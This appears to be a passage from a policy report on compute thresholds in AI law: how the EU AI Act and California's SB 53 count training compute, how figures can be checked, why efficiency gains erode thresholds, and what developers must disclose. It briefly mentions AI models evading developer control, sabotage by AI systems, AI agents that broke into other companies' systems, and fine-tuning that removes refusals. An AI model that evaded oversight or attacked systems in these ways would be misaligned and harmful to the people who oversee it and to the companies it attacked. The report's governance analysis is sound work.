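| Testing the finished model | Does not count | Counts, unless it serves only to reduce risks to society |

Discarded runs complicate the count because developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose a company trains three candidates with 4 × 10^25 operations each and releases one. The released model is below 10^26, but the three together took 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines exclude experiments that help only through what people learn from them, but they do not directly address a choice between finished candidates. They do count rejected samples of synthetic data, because the developer needed them to find the best ones, and the same reasoning could apply to rejected models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute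 Accounting* would count all three runs.

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two trained separately. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the Commission would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which does not fit a merged model with two original runs.

Distillation produces the widest range of totals. Suppose the invented model is the teacher for a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 10^25 operations, and training the small model on this text takes another 6 × 10^24. A developer who counts only the small model's training gets 6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's text counts as synthetic data if the developer keeps it private, so the total is 1.6 × 10^25 and the small model exceeds the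 European threshold. If the developer also includes the teacher's training, the total rises to about 1.26 × 10^26, which also exceeds the American threshold. SB 53 refers to training runs and modifications, so its wording seems to fit the lowest of the three figures best.

*Practical Principles* gives a real example, measured in money rather than compute. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

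A broad count would close such gaps, but it is harder to apply. Companies share research, data and tools between projects, so it is often unclear how much of an experiment belongs to which model. A developer who buys answers from another company's model may have to estimate how much computation they took, perhaps from the price. *Practical Principles* accepts such estimates and exempts from the count open models and data that a developer obtains free from others. It suggests still counting material that the same developer released shortly before, for instance within six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

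### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, which used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, a third is about 3.7 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, three times the threshold for a new model to enter the EU's top tier, without becoming a provider under this rule.

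The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of additional text takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. The same modification could therefore have fallen above or below a single absolute limit, depending on the model's size.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute has to use a substitute limit. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose. For the invented model, the substitute limit is one-eleventh of the normal one, so a modifier has good reason to find out the true figure.

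A company that exceeds the limit for a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and meet that tier's duties, though its technical documentation need only cover the modification. The Commission expects few companies to reach the limit at present. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Training away a model's refusals, for example, would use far less computation than the limit.

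California has no comparable rule, and its definitions support different conclusions. The count for a frontier model includes the original training run, which suggests that a lightly modified copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has used only a little. The definition of a developer probably exempts most modifiers, but the law does not specify how to treat a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own.

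### Checking a developer's figure

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figure a developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical mechanism for verifying compute in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order or the UK's voluntary arrangements. SB 53 does not create one either, although it instructs California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when the department recommends changes to the law's definitions.

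On paper, the EU has the most access to information about training compute. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources they used, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, can demand it. In practice, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

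An inspector with access to a company's records can compare the two methods of counting. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the possible checks, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. If the invented model's developer had reported only 6 × 10^25 operations, that would imply its 50,000 chips had run at 23% utilization for 60 days. The inspector could then ask what else the chips had been doing. To make such questions easier to answer, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes itemized reports, similar to financial accounts, in which developers justify each estimate and exemption.

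Outsiders have to estimate training compute from published parameters, token counts and chip numbers. The research organization Epoch AI does this for many models. By mid-2025, it had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For more than a third of these models, Epoch AI could not tell whether they exceeded that level. Limited disclosure by frontier companies makes estimation harder. Erben, Negele and colleagues observed that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

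The billing records of cloud companies are better evidence. The invented model would appear in them as 72 million chip-hours. Ansari considers checks against these records possible today, and describes a proposal for cloud companies to keep a running total for each customer and issue a warning when the total approaches a threshold. Researchers have also built classifiers that recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. These were 95% accurate in one set of tests, but no one has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a training run between several cloud companies.

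Electricity use is a rougher indicator. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

For international agreements, where a government might help to hide a project, researchers have proposed more demanding checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Some would have inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run to check the result, or have developers supply cryptographic proof of what they ran. These methods can expose a false declaration but not an undeclared run. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of the chips in the invented example, so a site with 50,000 would be hard to hide. Smaller sites are much harder to find. Epoch AI had located facilities with only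 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had looked only for large facilities and had traced more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner.

The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Engineers have proposed sealed processors that would monitor everything a chip does, or small circuits that would let it perform only an authorized number of operations. Ansari says such meters still need research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get them into enough chips.

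## Where a compute threshold fails, and how it can be revised

Even an exact count of training compute is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. The ability that developers can get from a given amount of compute has changed since lawmakers chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and it is still changing. Some capable models now stay below a threshold, while cheaper chips and larger budgets bring a growing number of ordinary models above it. A legislature cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, because it would have to lower it to cover the capable models and raise it to exclude the ordinary ones.

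### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. They select better training text, redesign the network or change how training corrects the weights. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at first takes far fewer three years later:

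10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could then train a model with that ability and stay below even the European threshold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is close to a tripling of efficiency each year. The estimate was highly uncertain, with plausible halving times from 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to an ability that initially takes 10^26 operations to achieve.

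| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |

The estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out whatever developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

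Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, questioned whether compute is a reliable measure of risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released about seven months earlier with more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in compute was smaller because Meta trained its model on much more text. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes Hooker's position as the view that the relation between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute need not mean more risk.

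In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, expect new model designs to widen the gap between compute and capability. Many developers already use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token needs a tenth of the operations it would need if it used them all. Google DeepMind's experimental Griffin model performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think it highly likely that such designs will make the thresholds in current laws obsolete.

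That conclusion is too strong for the leading developers, who can use the same savings and have mostly used them to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones. A new ability therefore tends to appear first in a very large model, whose developer has to publish a risk assessment. This warns governments before smaller developers can reproduce the ability below the threshold. Based on the figures in the table, governments have about one to four years of warning before the compute needed for an ability falls from the American threshold to the European one.

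A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous three years later, when training it takes a twentieth of the compute. California's legislature recognized this in SB 53. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote its finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that additional legislation may then be needed.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

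*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why developers turned to ways of improving models other than pre-training. Scaling up pre-training takes more text as well as more chips. One estimate Caputo cites puts the world's stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens, while leading models at the time seemed to use about 15 trillion. Even so, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the limit of what pre-training alone can achieve with the available resources, and acknowledges that researchers disagreed about whether companies had reached it.

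Reinforcement learning is one way past that limit, and California counts it towards the threshold. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more ability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute may differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5, a stronger model released about six months after GPT-4.5, had probably taken less compute to train. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further after pre-training. OpenAI has published neither model's total, and the estimate does not establish that GPT-5 fell below 10^26. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, so the case weakens the link between compute and ability but does not eliminate it.

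Compute at the time of use is harder to fit into these laws. Ansari describes several ways it can make a model more capable. A model can reason longer before it answers or make many attempts at one problem, or several copies can work on the problem together. Developers can also build software around a model that gives it tools and a lasting memory and lets it work in repeated steps.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer program in 2% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

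1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

if the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens from the invented model with 500 billion active parameters, all 100 attempts take about 10^18 operations, or a hundred-millionth of the American threshold. The method suits hacking, where the attacker can run each attempt and see what happens. It helps less with a pathogen, where each test takes laboratory work.

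Ansari argues that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough compute when answering. He cites no experiment for this hundredfold difference. He surveyed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none of them imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when answering. The European Commission's guidelines do count such compute in one case, when a developer uses a model to generate private training data.

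Legislators could not simply add this compute to the total. A developer trains each version of a model once, but people use that version millions of times, some for a one-line answer and others for a week of automated work. The developer does not know in advance how much compute a customer will use, and an open-weight developer never finds out. A limit on compute per task would have to apply to whoever runs the model, which is often not the company that trained it.

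High running costs provide some protection, because someone who needs thousands of long attempts for every task has to rent or own many chips, and cloud companies can notice large customers. Ansari discusses proposals to make these companies verify who rents their chips for AI development, as banks verify their customers. He thinks the same approach could in principle cover the use of models, but it would have to deal with huge numbers of small automated requests instead of a few long training runs. It would not reach people who run a compressed model on their own computers.

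### Distilled, expanded and assembled models

A developer can also reuse work from earlier training runs. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques for building a model with frontier abilities below a training threshold. One is extra compute at the time of use, and the other three are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, and model expansion.

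In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds layers or widens the existing ones, and continues training from the old weights. The larger model starts with what the small one learned, so it needs less training than it would from random weights. Suppose the small model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the expanded one takes another 7 × 10^25. A developer who counted only the second run would stay below the 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition seems to require the full count, because it includes material modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". It is less clear whether the first run counts if another company trained the small model.

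It can also be unclear whether to count the compute spent on reused components. A company might take an image-processing network that someone else trained, attach it to its own language model and train the two together briefly. The European Commission would count the compute used to train the borrowed weights, but California's text can be read either way. For both expansion and reuse, a clear rule about which compute to count would solve most of the problem, since the earlier compute went into weights that are still in the model.

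Distillation is harder to deal with because the new model contains none of the teacher's weights. The new model's developer may have bought the answers from a competitor, and may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, or even which model produced an answer. In the earlier example, the small model's compute total varied about twentyfold depending on how much of the teacher's compute the developer included.

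New York tried to cover distillation directly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a RAISE Act definition that included models distilled from a model above the compute and cost thresholds, and an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same criteria. Such a clause covers a small model because of its origin, regardless of its own training compute. New York later amended its definitions to align with California's, which do not mention distillation. A distillation clause also needs its own lower limit, because thousands of developers train small, harmless models partly on the answers of larger ones.

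Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suspect that a fixed threshold will influence what developers build. Some might choose designs that use less compute for legal rather than technical reasons. Others might stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. They give no example of a developer doing either. A company competing to have the strongest model would lose far more in sales by stopping early than it would spend on publishing a framework and some reports. The temptation to stay under the threshold is greater for a company whose planned model would only just exceed it, and would grow if legislatures imposed heavier duties at the same threshold.

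### More models above the threshold

The number of models above each threshold is rising. In mid-2024, only a handful exceeded 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% ranges). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

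Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast precisely, because developers do not publish the training compute of most closed models released in 2026. A model's price and speed give some indication of its size, but little indication of the number of training tokens or the amount of reinforcement learning.

The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the result "scope creep", meaning that a law aimed at a few rich companies gradually covers many more. The number of covered companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company often trains several. The revenue test also keeps most of the heavier duties away from small developers. The greater burden may fall on the government, because an office that receives reports on 100 models, most of them well behind the best, has less time for the few that can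 do something new.

Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that would instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. Hooker likewise preferred thresholds that change as the field does over fixed ones. But a developer could apply such a rule only if it knew how much compute its competitors' largest model used, which companies keep secret. A government could collect the figures confidentially and publish an updated threshold each year.

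A moving threshold would also exempt older models as the frontier advanced, even though they were as dangerous as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the law. If a legislature wants early notice of abilities that no model has had before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it wants to cover every model that could help to cause a catastrophe, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. A falling threshold would eventually cover so many developers that compute would no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, and the law would need tests of ability instead.

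### Whether an imperfect filter is enough

Critics of compute thresholds often want to keep them for a limited purpose. Ansari considers them necessary but insufficient, and would use them as a "pre-screen" for models that might be highly capable. He cites work by Pistillo and colleagues that defends thresholds as a practical tool, provided that governments also test models' capabilities and monitor them after release. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might escape it. They also quote the trade group Chamber of Progress, which called the threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk".

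A compute threshold is easier to defend in a law whose main purpose is to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so it can miss some models as long as it covers the companies where new dangers first appear.

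A compute threshold would be a poor basis for a law meant to control every dangerous model. The EU can bring a model below its threshold under its rules by designating it. California has no such power, so a model that stays below 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53 however capable it is. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

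Ansari looks for the missing protection at the point where people use models. He assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a provider runs, and enforcing limits. For fifteen of them, he finds that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This count measures only availability, and he warns that the tools' reliability under attack varies widely. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model. A second assessor re-rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

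These tools could help a government deal with hosted models that a training threshold misses. They are weakest against stolen and open weights, because people can run those models without going through a provider. A law that replaced training thresholds with monitoring of use would also apply too late to affect how a developer protects the weights during training.

### How the EU and California can change the number

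Thresholds can last longer than intended. Caputo notes that President Biden's order set interim thresholds, which the Secretary of Commerce was to replace with new criteria. The order is no longer in force, but state bills copied its figure of 10^26.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a vote to approve it. The threshold was still 10^25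 in December 2026.

California considered giving officials a similar power. SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation and kept the original definition in force until then, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make adjustments, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly's analysis.

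Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change them. New California statutes usually take effect in the January after the governor signs them. A recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would probably not change the threshold before January 2028, and by then training might be three times as efficient. The procedure is slower than the European one, but it requires elected legislators to approve any extension of the law to new companies.

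The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, asks for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
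- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training or release
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The requirement to track the frontier suggests a threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow. The last three criteria favor a published number of operations over capability tests, because developers can run those tests only once a model at least partly exists. They also weigh against a threshold based on a competitor's secret compute figure, unless the state publishes the number beforehand. The statute has no rule for how the department should choose if the simplest definition misses the most capable models.

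The department must also align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would not change the 10^26 figure, but its spending test could replace the state's $500 million revenue test for large developers. One federal regulation, the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology, already contains compute thresholds for another purpose. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The department could treat the rule as a precedent for a lower threshold, although it limits investment to protect national security and does not manage the risks of a developer's own models.

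### California's first review

Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California's register of mandated reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing in August, and there was no public sign of the report by early December. According to *Trust but Verify*, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

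Governor Newsom started a separate, faster review in September, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on outside evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks of safety documents, emergency shutdown and a broader definition of reportable incidents, but not on the definition of a frontier model.

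*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals that could make the compute threshold less important. One would have the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include developers whose models never reach 10^26 operations. The announcement does not explain how the standards would apply to a small company that builds, say, a translation tool.

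Other proposals would measure the compute a company uses to automate AI development. Developers would have to disclose the amount, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also limit how much compute a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Such a limit would apply to a company's activity over a period rather than to the training of one model, so it could include failed experiments and the compute used to run models, most of which current thresholds leave out. Officials would also have to decide which work counts as AI research by an AI system when engineers and models write code together. Neither proposal is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged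 to pursue the plan.

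## What developers must publish

SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. A frontier AI framework describes how a company manages catastrophic risk from all its frontier models, and a transparency report accompanies each new model. Companies produced both before any law required them. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published frameworks, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). Many also released a system card with each model, describing the model and their tests of it. According to CSIS, the most ambitious state bills failed, and those that became law were more modest and mirrored industry practice. California's legislature acted because it found some developers' voluntary reports inconsistent and insufficient.

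### The frontier AI framework

Only large frontier developers need a framework. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
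3. applying mitigations that depend on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively within the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
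8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Under this wording, a cyberattack that a person closely directs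 with a model's help does not count, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

The thresholds in the second item concern what a model can do and are separate from the compute threshold that brings the developer under the law. A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses its biological threshold when it helps people without laboratory training complete a dangerous procedure in a controlled trial. The company chooses the test, the passing mark and the response. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, SB 53 does not prescribe standards or methods, but a company must follow any it writes into its framework. A breach can bring a civil penalty.

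The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end without any change. If the company makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of the change weeks later. The law does not define "material".

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A university spin-off with a frontier model but no sales could meet these requirements with a one-page report that doesn't mention risk.

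Large frontier developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for this model

A developer can put all of this in its system card instead of writing a separate report. The law encourages further disclosure but does not specify how detailed the summaries must be. For example, a company might write that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. This summarizes the assessment and its result, but a reader cannot tell how many tests there were, how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers, or how close the model came to the threshold. A company that used no outside evaluators can simply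 say so.

The framework's sixth subject is how the company decides whether a model has changed substantially, so the company largely determines for itself which updates need a new report. A developer that improves a model in many small steps could publish fewer reports than one that makes the same improvements in two large releases.

The duty also depends on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can give a model to outside testers without publishing a report. It can also use a model internally for months, perhaps to write code for the next one, before publishing a report. The framework has to cover extensive internal use, but the assessments of particular models go to the state in confidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,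 Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what such disclosures should contain and proposes four categories of information: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures around it and who oversees that use. Some of this could go into system cards and some into the confidential reports, since disclosure also carries risks.

### False statements and redactions

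SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. The ban is not limited to documents the law requires, so it seems to also cover blog posts and executives' interviews. A true statement can also be misleading, for instance if a company reports three tests that a model passed and omits a fourth that it failed.

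The ban has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. The exception probably applies if a company tests a model carefully and reports that it cannot help with a pathogen, even if a researcher later finds a prompt that gets such help. If the company ran only a few careless tests, a sincere belief in the result would not be enough.

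Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a company might state that it removed two paragraphs on how it isolates its weight storage because they would help an intruder.

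Developers do not need an official's approval before redacting, and they do not have to file the full text with the state. Trade secrecy is the broadest ground for redaction, because a company can describe much of its testing method as commercially valuable. The five-year rule offers some protection against abuse by preserving the full text, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version.

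### What New York and Illinois change

New York and Illinois adopted the ten subjects, both tiers of the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the redaction rule almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

New York's framework requirement differs from California's mainly in a few words. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework that states only a general attitude to outside testing might satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend in New York. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial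 Services, may also add publication duties by regulation, such as requiring developers to publish information after a critical safety incident. California's law does not provide for adding duties this way.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, contacts and principal owners. For a privately held company, that means everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

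The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar statement, renewed every year rather than every two years as in New York. It also requires large developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that software can extract and compare them. The auditors that Illinois will require may read the unredacted versions of published documents, so someone outside the company can see what it removed.

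| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, on the Act's wording |
| Ban on false statements | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Lawyers disagree about when transparency reports start in Illinois. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts the date at 1 January 2028. The Act delays the framework and the audits until then but gives no separate date for the reports, which suggests that they start when the Act takes effect, a year earlier. Large developers would then have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, which is awkward but matters little in practice because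 the same companies already need a framework in California.

### The European documents

EU officials receive more documents than California's do, but the public receives fewer. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation on the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, and data origins, and on the computation and energy used. A provider whose model has systemic risk must add its evaluation methods and results. The AI Office can request all of this, but the provider does not have to publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about its abilities and limits.

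The main public document is a summary of the training data, which the provider writes using a European Commission template. It describes the types of data and the main sources, including the internet domains where the provider collected the most text. The summary helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, but it contains very little information about catastrophic risk. The duty applies to general-purpose models above and below the 10^25 threshold, and none of the three state laws imposes a similar one.

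Most of the safety documents come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that providers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a safety and security framework, much like the American one. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based mainly on the code. In its risk assessment process, the provider identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. For each model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a model report describing the assessments and safeguards and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory publishes summaries of the framework and the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

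The European rules on revision are somewhat stricter than California's. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) notes that signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months and explain in a changelog how and why each update changed it. They then have five business days to give the update to the AI Office. The Office can therefore compare the full texts of successive versions, while a researcher may have only what the company chose to publish. California relies more on outside readers, who can find faults that officials miss but see only the redacted text.

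### One company's framework

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had published voluntarily since 2023.

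The new framework follows the statutory list closely in several places. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. These categories correspond to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the last two are also relevant to the tenth subject, the company's own use of its models. The framework addresses the second subject with a tiered system for evaluating capabilities, which SB 53 expressly allows. It also covers the third and eighth subjects, mitigations and the company's response to a safety incident.

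Anthropic promises more than the law requires on updates, the sixth subject. Within 30 days of a material change, it will publish a changelog as well as a justification. Zhu found that the changelog described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from its website. Readers therefore could not check the listed changes against the earlier texts. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old versions online.

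Commitments are harder to track when they are split between two documents. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document. Anthropic did not explain this move in its account of the revision, so someone who read only the voluntary policy might have concluded that the commitments were gone. Version 3.0 also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline, and the account did not mention this either.

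### How specific the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough assessment of frameworks, dates from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored the twelve voluntary frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere's lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%.

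The table gives the median score for each of the four groups of criteria and the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve. The last column lists the closest subjects in SB 53.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined | Closest subjects in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Capability thresholds |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | Capability thresholds |
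| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Mitigations; weight security |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Third parties; internal governance |

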